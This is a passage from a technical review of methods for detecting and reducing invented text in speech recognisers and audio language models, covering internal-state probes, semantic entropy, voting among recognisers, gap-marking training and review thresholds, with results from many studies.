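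The probe's performance depended heavily on its training data. When Yao and colleagues trained it on charts, maps and web pages, it scored 0.50 on mixed reading tasks, 0.56 on photographs and documents, and 0.55 on video. Never answering would have scored about the same on photographs and documents, and at least as well on the other two. Training on the mixed reading tasks, the most varied dataset, gave an average of 0.67 on the other three datasets.

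They also took probes trained on photographs and documents and tested them on altered versions of the same data, with blurred or masked text, unanswerable questions, or an expression of doubt added before the answer. The average score was 0.825, which they take as evidence that the probes learned a general signal of uncertainty. The score may partly reflect such a signal, but blurring or masking the text also makes more answers wrong, so a probe that abstains too readily would score well. The probes' failures on other datasets are better evidence of how they would perform in a new setting.

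### What an operator needs to run these checks

The methods in this section that compare or probe internal states need access to the model itself, which commercial services that return only text or token probabilities do not provide. Even with an open model, attention features take extra memory and computation, and much of the software that speeds up attention never stores the full set of attention weights.

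Probes also need labelled outputs from the particular model. The numbers in one model's state have no fixed meaning in another's, so a developer who changes recognisers has to collect and label new outputs and retrain the probe. An automatic labelling rule like the one Waldendorf and colleagues used avoids most of the manual work but misses many fabrications. *Residual Stream Contrast* needs no labels to calculate its score, though an operator still needs some to choose a threshold.

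An operator who uses a closed service could run its transcripts through an open model such as Whisper, once with the recording and once without. This would show whether Whisper's prediction of the text depended on the audio, which is not quite the same as whether the service's output did. The published results also cover only Whisper's own transcripts. The test might still catch an invented recipe, provided that the recording doesn't lead Whisper to predict the same recipe.

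## Comparing several sampled outputs

Someone using a closed service can't inspect the model's internal states, but can run the same recording several times and compare the results. The runs should agree if the recording determines the output, but may differ if the model is guessing. Koenecke and colleagues compared two Whisper runs in this way to look for fabrications.

The runs need some randomness, so the temperature has to be above 0.

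### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording alone exaggerates disagreement, because "Monterey" and "The ship landed at Monterey" are different strings but the same answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ in meaning:

1. Sample several answers, commonly ten.
2. Have a language model test whether one answer implies another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
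3. Estimate the probability of each group, either from its share of the samples or by adding up the probabilities of its answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −(sum over groups of p × ln p).

Suppose a model generates ten answers to a question about where a ship landed. Six are Monterey, three are Ontario and one is Mexico City. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. A system that withholds answers when the entropy is above 0.5 would withhold this one.

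Now suppose that all ten samples name Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Martin Luther's writings of 1521. Gutenberg had died in 1468, but the single group has a share of 1, so the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The speech model Qwen2-Audio gave this answer in tests by Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*

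Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that the original work on detecting hallucinations with semantic entropy set confidently wrong answers aside as a separate problem. They studied text questions where a model gave the right answer substantial probability but began with a wrong one. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 with 72 billion. At 0.57, ten samples would still usually disagree. One answer would need a probability of 0.95 for all ten to agree about 60% of the time. But if larger models keep getting more certain, sampling will reveal fewer of their mistakes.

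### Spoken questions with no answer

Nesterenko and colleagues tested how models respond when a recording doesn't answer the question they are asked. They compared Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound directly, with a cascade in which Whisper medium transcribes the recording and a text model answers from the transcript.

The first test used 100 questions about synthetic speech, 40 of them unanswerable. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable ones. Adding an instruction to reply "The audio does not provide that information" when the audio lacked the answer cut this rate to 17.5%, but the model also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. With the same instruction, the cascade, which answered from a written transcript, invented answers to only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. A transcript seemed to be enough for a model to abstain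 when it should.

That advantage disappeared in a second test, with 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people. Crowdworkers had written the 235 unanswerable questions to look answerable. Even with the instruction, Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8% of them and the cascade 67.7%.

Both the voices and the questions had changed between the tests. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages.

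| System | Unanswerable questions answered, synthetic → human | Answerable questions right, synthetic → human |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 92.1% → 92.9% | 90.9% → 81.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio with the instruction | 78.6% → 72.2% | 87.5% → 79.5% |
| Cascade | 64.3% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 71.6% |
| Cascade with the instruction | 11.1% → 65.9% | 86.4% → 71.6% |

Human speech made the cascade far worse at abstaining, probably because of transcription errors such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". The changes in Qwen2-Audio's fabrication rate were small and could be due to chance. Its rate seems to have depended on the questions instead, since with the instruction and synthetic speech it was 17.5% on the first set and 78.6% on the harder questions. A developer who tests on synthetic speech and easy questions could therefore greatly overestimate how well a system abstains.

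The instruction is still worth including for Qwen2-Audio. On the 376 questions, it reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 94.0% to 69.8% and raised over-refusal only from 0% to 0.7%. The cascade improved by a similar amount, but its over-refusal rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. Training a model to abstain is a stronger measure than instructing it to.

#### Predicting which questions the model will answer

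The researchers then tried to predict which of the 235 unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. Semantic entropy over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.506, about chance. For 92% of the questions, the ten samples were either all judged to be answers or all judged to be refusals. Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the model repeats the same invented answer every time, so there is no disagreement to detect.

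A probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.773. It used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, to predict how often the ten samples would be wrong. Probes that used only the states at the audio positions were close to chance or below it, so the useful signal seems to lie in how the model relates the question to the recording. Jasiński and colleagues found that probes on Whisper's decoder states can similarly detect fabricated transcripts, but only once there is a transcript to check.

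The model went on to answer all but 25 of the 235 questions, so the 95% interval for the probe is wide, at 0.671 to 0.863. The score of 0.773 was also the best of 16 configurations. Several others scored between 0.70 and 0.77, so the probe probably works, but its exact accuracy is uncertain.

The comparison also puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Ten refusals agree with each other as well as ten identical invented answers do, so both sets get an entropy of 0, but an operator can recognise a refusal by reading it. Distinguishing invented answers from correct ones is harder in practice, and the researchers tested neither method on this because they left out the answerable questions. The 92% figure is also weaker evidence of repeated inventions than it appears, because ten different invented answers would all get the same verdict.

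### Where sampling gives better results

In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) found that semantic entropy worked fairly well on other audio questions. They tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. Each model gave its main answer at a temperature of 0.1 and then ten samples at 1.0. The table shows the published AUROC figures for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the three models. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

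| Score | General audio questions (four benchmarks) | Unanswerable questions | Sounds not in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Entropy per token | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On general questions, grouping by meaning was clearly better than token entropy. On the other two tests, the gap was small, and the best method depended on the model. P(True) scored between 0.52 and 0.89 on unanswerable questions, but for Audio Flamingo 3 it fell to 0.44 on absent sounds, which is worse than guessing.

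The 0.75 on unanswerable questions and the 0.506 in the spoken question study come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Kuan and colleagues used AQUA-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes "none of the above" as an option. Nesterenko and colleagues say that it contains no speech and that offering this option is itself a hint. The AUROC also differs because it compares wrong answers with right ones. A voice assistant that answers freely is closer to Nesterenko and colleagues' setting.

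A method that ranks right answers above wrong ones well may still keep mostly wrong answers if the model is rarely right. On AQUA-Bench, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for Audio Flamingo 3, but the model got only 18% of the questions right. The accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over all rejection levels, was only 34%.

The benefit of comparing samples also depends on the length of the output. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on questions about images. On multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into only about 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, which left little disagreement to measure. Across all the short-answer tests, semantic entropy scored 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 for the highest token entropy in one extra pass at a temperature of 1. On long answers, semantic entropy scored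 much higher than token entropy, at 0.72 against 0.57.

For transcripts, even long ones, comparing samples word by word is probably safer than using semantic entropy, which groups them by meaning. There are many good ways to describe an image, but only one correct sequence of words for a recording. Grouping by meaning could also hide a substitution that matters, for example if the language model treats two similar drug names as equivalent.

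The evidence is also discouraging for language models that work from a supplied text, as a recogniser works from a recording. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including semantic entropy and other sampling methods, on three language models. Many worked reasonably well on short factual questions, but most were close to chance at finding statements that the supplied text did not support. For one model, Llama-2-13B, output length in tokens did better than any of the 46 scores, with an AUROC of 0.75.

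### Measuring doubt at the first token

Sampling may be unnecessary if the model's doubt is already visible when it begins to answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured the entropy at the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They kept the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated

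first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.85. If all 100 are equally likely, the confidence is 0.

Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of two factual collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, and did so from memory. The sampling method took ten extra answers to each question and calculated the share that meant the same as the main answer.

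| Questions | First-token confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.793 |

The figures are AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, so it is fair to say that one decode matched eleven. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the samples mostly measured uncertainty that was already detectable from the first token.

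The method suits short answers because the first token often commits the model to a particular name. A transcript has no equivalent position. In the bread recording, the invented recipe starts partway through, and software can't locate that point in advance. Gabriel and Wang also warn that the score can't be relied on to catch falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability.

### Voting among recognisers

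Using a different model partly avoids the problem of one model repeating its own mistake. Fiscus introduced ROVER, a method for doing this with pipeline recognisers, in 1997. *MOVER* (2025) explains that ROVER assumes each system makes different errors. ROVER aligns the transcripts into a row of slots, like those in a confusion network, and usually picks the word with the most votes in each slot.

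Suppose three recognisers transcribe the bread recording as follows:

- take the bread and add butter in a large mixing bowl
- pick the bread and peanut butter
- pick the bread and peanut butter

"Pick" beats "take" by two votes to one, and "peanut" beats "add". In each of the five slots after "butter", two recognisers have no word, so the empty word wins and the combined transcript leaves out the mixing bowl.

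Voting still improves end-to-end generators. *Sommelier* (2026) combined Whisper large-v3 with Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet and cut the word error rate to 3.92%, from 6.26% for Whisper alone. For example, voting replaced Whisper's "Yeah., Yeah., Yeah." with Canary's correct transcript, "Yeah, big decision for Dan". Because the comparison is only with Whisper, part of the gain may come from adding recognisers that are more accurate than Whisper.

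The benefit was larger on difficult audio in a company's Greek-English service. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining three models with different designs reduced the word error rate on overlapping speech from 53.35% to 37.87%. The combination passed all nine of the company's tests, while single models passed between four and seven. One test required no invented text on 1,500 clips of silence and noise. Voting among the models may not fully explain the result on silence and noise, because the developers had also added a voice detector and confidence thresholds to one of them.

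Even the weakest recogniser can be useful in a vote if its errors differ from the others'. *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026) combined seven recognisers by voting on recordings of elderly rural speakers. One of them, SeamlessM4T-v2, initially had the highest word error rate of the candidates, at 62.73%, but became one of the most effective voters after fine-tuning. Using all seven reduced the error rate to 36.25%, which is 1.97 percentage points lower than the best single model and a small gain for running seven recognisers.

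### When recognisers share their errors

The benefit of a second model depends on how often both fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If two recognisers each fabricate text on 10% of difficult clips and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 3.7%.

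Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read from the internal states of 15 language models whether each model judged statements to be true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation.

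Other tests of language models found even stronger agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often chose a popular wrong option.

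Recognisers can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice question allows. When two of them fabricate text, comparing their outputs will usually reveal it if the words differ. The comparison is less reliable when recognisers invent the same stock phrases. Barański and colleagues found thirteen words and phrases that all seven recognisers in HALAS had invented, including "thank you" as well as common words like "the" and "and". If two of three recognisers transcribe silence as "thank you", a majority vote keeps it.

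Shared training data is a likely reason for some of this overlap. The three standard Whisper versions had the most similar fabrications in HALAS. Zolkepli points out that developers also trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, and, through a dataset called Granary, Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. Filters first remove many of Whisper's fabrications from this data. Zolkepli argues that the training data then contains no examples showing that the invented text is wrong, so the new models inherit the tendency to fabricate.

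That argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test whether Canary or Parakeet fabricates the same text as Whisper. Canary's developers also added non-speech audio to its training data to reduce fabrication. HALAS can't show how often recognisers fabricate the same text either, because Barański and colleagues chose recordings on which the transcripts differed. Operators should at least check how each recogniser's training transcripts were made, and should not count three models trained on Whisper's output as three independent votes.

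### Cost and the errors disagreement can reveal

The table gives each method's computing requirements as a multiple of those for one ordinary output. Most of the multiples come from Seifi and colleagues. The figure for three recognisers is the run time in *Sommelier* relative to Whisper alone.

| Method | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1× |
| Token entropy from a second pass, or P(True) | 2× |
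| Vote among three recognisers | About 3× |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | 6× |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11× |

Semantic entropy also needs a language model to group the answers. Using five samples instead of ten lowered its average AUROC on the image questions from 0.71 to 0.68, so five may be enough for some services. The samples can run in parallel on a graphics processor with spare capacity, as Bondarenko and colleagues suggest for repeated Whisper runs. This saves time but not computation, and a voice assistant still has to wait for every sample before it can reply.

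Disagreement between transcripts is most useful when the model gives several words similar probabilities, or when the text it makes up changes from run to run, as it did in the bread recording. It can also reveal an omission, which token scores can't. If one transcript contains "not" and the others leave it out, an editor can check that moment in the recording. A majority vote would delete the word, so the software should keep the differences as well as the majority text.

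Agreement between outputs is not evidence of accuracy when the same cause affects every run. Ten samples may repeat one invented answer, and several recognisers may mishear a faint name in the same way or write the same stock phrase over silence. An operator can screen out silence by running a voice detector before any vote. To catch a confidently invented answer, the operator needs evidence from outside the samples, such as whether the answer changes when the recording is removed.

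## Training the generator to leave gaps or decline

Checks that run after transcription can only be applied to text the generator has already produced. A developer can also train the generator to mark words it can't identify, so that the decoder outputs "[gap] the bread" directly. Huang and colleagues published a way to do this with Whisper in April 2026.

### Making targets from the model's own errors

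They added one token to Whisper's vocabulary, a placeholder for speech that the model cannot identify. They then made the training targets as follows:

1. Run the unmodified model on transcribed recordings.
2. Align its output with the reference.
3. Keep the text that matches.
4. Replace wrong or extra text with placeholders, one for each token it contained.
5. Add placeholders where the model left words out, one for each missing token.

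If the speaker says "take ten milligrams daily" and Whisper outputs "take two milligrams", the target is "take [gap] milligrams [gap]". In the supervised stage, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper's decoder on such targets for eight passes through the data.

The target doesn't contain "ten", so the model learns to leave a gap there instead of recognising the word. Step 4 also treats invented text like misheard text, so the target for the bread recording would have a row of gaps in place of the invented text about the mixing bowl.

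The next stage is reinforcement learning. For each recording, the model generates eight transcripts at a temperature of 0.7, and a formula scores each one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then raises the probability of transcripts that scored well compared with the other seven. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

### A score that puts a price on gaps

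Word error rate can't serve as the reward because it has no way to treat a gap differently from a wrong word. Huang and colleagues therefore defined a reliability-aware score:

score = share of reference words correct − (weighted edit cost / number of reference words)

The penalty for a wrong, extra or missing word is 1. The penalty for a gap is 0.5064 for each word it covers, or 0.5064 in total if it covers none. The table applies these penalties to "take ten milligrams daily".

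| Output | Share correct | Cost per reference word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| take ten milligrams daily | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| take [gap] milligrams daily | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| take two milligrams daily | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| take milligrams daily | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| [gap] | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |

Omitting the dose without marking the gap scores the same as getting it wrong, which is sensible because a reader may not notice the omission. Replacing the whole sentence with a single gap scores far worse than either.

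The score also penalises invented text heavily. The transcript "Take the bread and add butter in a large mixing bowl" gets four of the six spoken words right and two wrong, and adds five more, so it scores −0.50. Replacing each error or run of errors with a gap gives "[gap] the bread and [gap] butter [gap]", which scores 0.41. Removing the last gap, where nothing was spoken, raises the score to 0.50.

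#### Where the 0.5064 comes from

The price of a gap comes from a listening test with 42 participants and 364 recordings of medical speech and meetings. Participants saw the correct transcript and two simulated outputs. One contained recognition errors, and the other had gaps in place of the errors and of a few correct words. They chose the one they considered more reliable, or said they couldn't decide. This produced 980 usable preferences. Huang and colleagues then fitted the price so that the difference between the two scores predicted the choices:

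P(prefers the version with gaps) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score with gaps − score with errors))

The two versions' scores differed by only 0.046 on average, which this formula converts to a preference of about 51% to 49%. That suggests people did not strongly favour gaps. They had the correct transcript, so they could see which words were wrong, whereas a doctor reading "two milligrams" in a real transcript could not. A test without the correct transcript might have measured the harm done by hidden errors, and so led to a smaller penalty for gaps relative to errors.

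#### When the score favours a guess

The price also determines how sure the model should be before it writes a word. If a word has probability *p* of being right, writing it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and a gap earns −0.5064. Writing the word is better whenever

*p* > (1 − 0.5064) / 2 = 0.25

So a model that maximises this score should write "ten milligrams" even if its confidence in the number is only 30%. Removing the penalty for gaps would raise the confidence threshold for writing a word only to 50%, which may suit captions but is far too low for a prescription. A developer who wants more caution has to increase the penalty for wrong words. If that penalty were 10 and the penalty for a gap stayed at 0.5064, the threshold would be 86%.

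### Results for Whisper-Tiny

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of the model. As a baseline, they replaced each word with a gap when the product of its token probabilities fell below a threshold, which they tuned separately for each dataset. Most thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.3, close to what the formula would give. The table gives the reliability-aware score on clean English audiobooks and on speech that mixes English and Mandarin.

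| Method | Clean English | Mixed English and Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper-Tiny | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Threshold on token probabilities | 0.865 | −0.065 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.870 | 0.405 |
| Both stages | 0.881 | 0.479 |
| Unmodified output with every error replaced by a gap | 0.903 | 0.377 |

The gaps in the last row were placed using the correct transcripts, so that row shows the best result that gaps alone could achieve with the original output. On clean English, training closed about half of the distance to that result, while thresholding closed about a ninth.

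On mixed speech, the trained model did better than perfect gaps alone would have, so it must also have recognised more words. The share of correct words rose from 58.7% to 73.9%. Each newly correct word counts twice, as a correct word and as an error avoided, so the rise accounts for about 0.30 of the total gain of 0.59. The final model's score is given as 0.479, but its published components give 0.445, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If 0.445 is right, better recognition would explain slightly more than half of the gain.

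The final model may have left very few gaps in the mixed speech. After the supervised stage, the penalty was low enough to show that gaps covered at least 20% of the spoken words. After reinforcement learning, 26.1% of the spoken words were still not correct and the penalty was 0.294 per word, which a model could produce by adding some extra words and leaving no gaps. Huang and colleagues explain that the model learned to write more words because the gain outweighed the penalty for additional mistakes. A reward that favours guessing at 25% confidence would encourage this.

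Huang and colleagues also did not fine-tune Whisper-Tiny on the plain transcripts of the same recordings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on mixed speech came from the placeholders. That model, with a threshold on its token probabilities, would be a fairer baseline than the unmodified one.

The method has also not been shown to reduce fabrication. The experiments do not count invented words separately from misheard ones, and they include no recordings of silence or music. The score is undefined for such recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. A developer would need a separate reward for them, such as 1 for an empty transcript and 0 for any text.

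### Unreadable characters in documents

Text readers have a similar problem with documents that are partly blurred or covered. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, introduced a benchmark called KIE-HVQA with 400 test items, made from images of identity cards, receipts and other documents that they had degraded artificially. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to distinguish three cases:

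- It transcribes a clear character.
- It transcribes a partly hidden character that a person could still recognise, but also lists it as unclear.
- It leaves a space for a character that nobody could read.

In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a fully covered "t" and "i". The model should write "Beau", leave a space and write "ful". Any reader of English could guess the missing letters correctly, but a model that fills gaps this way could also complete an identity number with digits that are not on the card.

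The reward is a weighted sum of how closely the model matches the correct list of clear characters, the correct list of unclear ones and the correct final text. Each match is

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Another term reduces the reward if the model gets the number of characters in a category wrong. He and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of this reasoning, then trained it with GRPO using this reward. The table gives the scores out of 100.

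| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained model, supervised stage | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The model already had most of its lead after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning added about six points. The starting point is uncertain because the published rows for a small and a large version of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL are identical, at 21.5, which looks like a copying error.

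The 28-point lead over GPT-4o probably exaggerates the difference in fabrication. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on clear characters, but it got the same score as the trained model on a standard test of reading text in scenes. A likely explanation is that the benchmark requires characters to be sorted into lists, which the trained model had been trained to do and GPT-4o had not. The similarity scores also don't measure how many characters a model invented.

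When He and colleagues rewarded only clear characters, the model scored 44.2 on unclear ones, compared with 57.3 after supervised training alone. Rewarding only the final text gave 54.1. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model less cautious if the reward ignores the unreadable parts. The full reward did not noticeably harm ordinary reading, as the trained model stayed within two points of the original on three standard tests.

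### How often audio models decline without this training

Many language models that accept audio can already decline to answer, but they do so unevenly. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds. Half the questions misdescribe the clip, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The others ask for knowledge beyond the clip. A language model checked each response for unsupported claims, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 90% of a sample.

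Even the two best models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash, made unsupported claims in 36.1% and 36.5% of their responses. The worst, MiMo-Audio, did so in 74.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three-quarters of the knowledge questions about speech and other sounds, which helped keep its rate of unsupported claims to 18.1% for speech and 15.2% for other sounds. Most models declined least often on music, where they also made the most unsupported claims.

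The two best models failed on different questions. The table gives the share of responses with unsupported claims for each of the four kinds of knowledge question.

| The question | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what no recording could establish, such as which microphone made it | 1.4% | 34.2% |
| Asks for an obscure detail | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| Cites a source that does not exist | 19.3% | 12.5% |
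| Contains a false statement, such as that Alberta is a US state | 54.6% | 25.8% |

Qwen2.5-Omni almost never invented a microphone, but it accepted more than half of the false statements. A developer who tested it only with unanswerable questions would greatly overrate it. The benchmark also can't reveal over-refusal, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%.

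*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to transcription. The researchers played 192 clips of noise to 11 models and asked what the speaker says. Ten of the models answered correctly less than 9% of the time. For one clip, GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and MiMo-Audio wrote "Thank you for watching!", a phrase Whisper is also known to hallucinate.

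The exception was Llama-Omni2, with 99.93%. However, its sample reply was that it had no access to the recording, so it may have earned this score by not using the audio. When asked what a woman says in recordings without a female speaker, it was right only 12.9% of the time. Other models, the worst being Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio, refused questions they could have answered. When given a recording and asked whether two voices overlapped, Gemini replied that it could not listen to audio files.

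Models may gain some ability to decline without being trained for it. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) reports that audio models tend to pick one of the offered answers even when none fits, but that explicit prompting and reasoning recover much of their ability to abstain. The instruction that Nesterenko and colleagues gave to Qwen2-Audio also helped, though its effect varied greatly with the questions.

### Blanket caution

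Training a model to output nothing can make it do so too often. Borodin and colleagues trained only the weights in Whisper small that score the end marker, so that the decoder would stop immediately on audio without speech. They tested the model on 300 non-speech and 300 speech clips that shared no recordings or speakers with the training data.

The share of non-speech clips for which the model produced text fell from 91.7% to 3.3%, but the number of spoken words missing from its transcripts rose from 1.6 to 33 per minute of speech. The model returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of very noisy ones and 38.7% of those with accented speakers. An average over all speakers would hide how many of the missing words came from people whose speech was harder to recognise.

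Borodin and colleagues weighed the two kinds of error with

cost = invented words per minute of non-speech + κ × deleted words per minute of speech

where κ is the harm of a deleted word relative to an invented one. The trained model did not have the lowest cost at any of the five values they tried, from 0.5 to 10. Simply adding 5 to the end marker's score was cheaper when κ was 0.5 or 1, and the unmodified Whisper was cheapest from 2 upwards. Training may still work better with more varied speech, but a developer should compare it with a simple adjustment before accepting its cost.

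### Rewards do not reliably set the level of caution

In theory, a developer can choose how cautious a model is by changing the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested this on factual questions in text. One of the methods they examined, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward *r* for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile if

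*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2

so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The first is almost the same as in the reliability-aware score.

The trained models hardly responded to the change in reward. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of one set of trivia questions under the three rewards. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, the opposite of what the formula predicts. So although Huang and colleagues' score encourages a 25% threshold, the trained Whisper's actual threshold could be quite different.

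Zhang and colleagues also tested whether abstention training makes a model better at choosing which answers to withhold. They compared TruthRL with a threshold on semantic entropy, set so that both systems answered the same share of questions. They found practically no difference, as 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% of those the threshold withheld. TruthRL still had a lower error rate among the answers it gave (26.9% against 31.3%), mainly because training had improved the answers themselves.

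They then trained the same models only to answer correctly and used a probe of the internal states to decide which answers to withhold, which brought the error rate down to 26.0%. The training often made the models' own confidence signals less useful, and the probe had to be refitted afterwards. These are text models answering from memory, so the result may not apply to speech. But in Huang and colleagues' mixed-language test, much of the gain also came from better recognition. A developer with transcribed speech from the target setting should probably fine-tune on it for accuracy first, then add a confidence model whose threshold can be changed without retraining.

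### Gaps learned for one kind of noise

Huang and colleagues' method helped most when the speech was hardest to hear, raising the reliability-aware score by 0.266 when the noise was as powerful as the speech, compared with 0.021 on clean recordings. But the noise was always artificial white noise, and the training data contained it at the same four levels as the test. The experiment therefore does not show that the model would leave gaps for a second voice, an echo or a dropped connection. A second voice is the hardest of these because the decoder can produce a clear transcript of the wrong speaker.

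When Borodin and colleagues trained the end marker on English, the change did not transfer reliably to other languages. With the larger models, a separate version trained on seven languages worked better on eight others, though Korean remained difficult. The smaller models again fabricated little but returned many empty transcripts.

### Whether a gap carries a probability

An editor can't tell from a gap how confident the model was in its best guess at the word. The decoder assigns the placeholder a probability, like any other token, and after the supervised stage this might work as a confidence score. The training targets contain a placeholder wherever the original model was wrong, so the trained probability should roughly follow that model's error rate on similar speech. However, these labels become outdated as the model improves.

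Reinforcement learning weakens this connection further, because the model gets the same reward for making the better choice between a word and a gap whether it gave that choice a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Huang and colleagues don't report how well the placeholder's probability matches the actual error rate.

The mix of training data also affects a learned abstention score. Borodin and colleagues trained Whisper's end marker on mixes ranging from 10% to 90% non-speech. The more non-speech in the mix, the further the end marker's score rose above that of the best alternative token. On average across six sizes of Whisper, going from 50% to 90% non-speech would raise this margin by about 2.8 for the same recording, enough to turn even odds between stopping and writing a word into about 17 to 1 in favour of stopping.

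An operator who wants a probability therefore has to calibrate the placeholder's score on held-out speech, as with any other token. Adding a constant to that score before softmax would also make gaps more or less frequent without retraining, as Borodin and colleagues did with the end marker. Nobody has published a test of either step on a recogniser trained to leave gaps.

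## Setting the threshold and handling rejected output

When an operator can adjust how often a system withholds text, the right rate depends on how much harm an invented passage does and how much work it takes to check one.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a passage has probability *p* of being invented. Letting an invented passage through costs E, and having somebody review a passage costs R. Publishing the passage unchecked then costs *p* × E on average, while reviewing it costs R whether or not anything is wrong. Reviewing is cheaper when

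*p* × E > R, or *p* > R / E

If publishing an invented passage is 50 times as bad as having to review a passage, the threshold is a risk of 1/50, or 0.02. Publishing 100 passages that each have a 3% risk would let through three inventions on average, which is as bad as 150 reviews, so it is better to review all 100. At a 1% risk, the one expected invention is as bad as 50 reviews, so it is better to publish.

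This is Chow's rule. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces it to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

A detector can be worth using under this rule even if most of its alarms are false. Given 10,000 segments, 100 of them fabricated, the detector that caught 82.2% of fabrications at a 5% false alarm rate would flag 577 segments and miss about 18 fabrications. If each missed fabrication counts as 50 reviews, the total is 577 + 17.8 × 50, or about 1,470 reviews, compared with 5,000 for publishing everything and 10,000 for reviewing everything. About one flagged segment in seven is fabricated, far above the one in 50 at which a review becomes worthwhile.

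### Calibrated scores or labelled data

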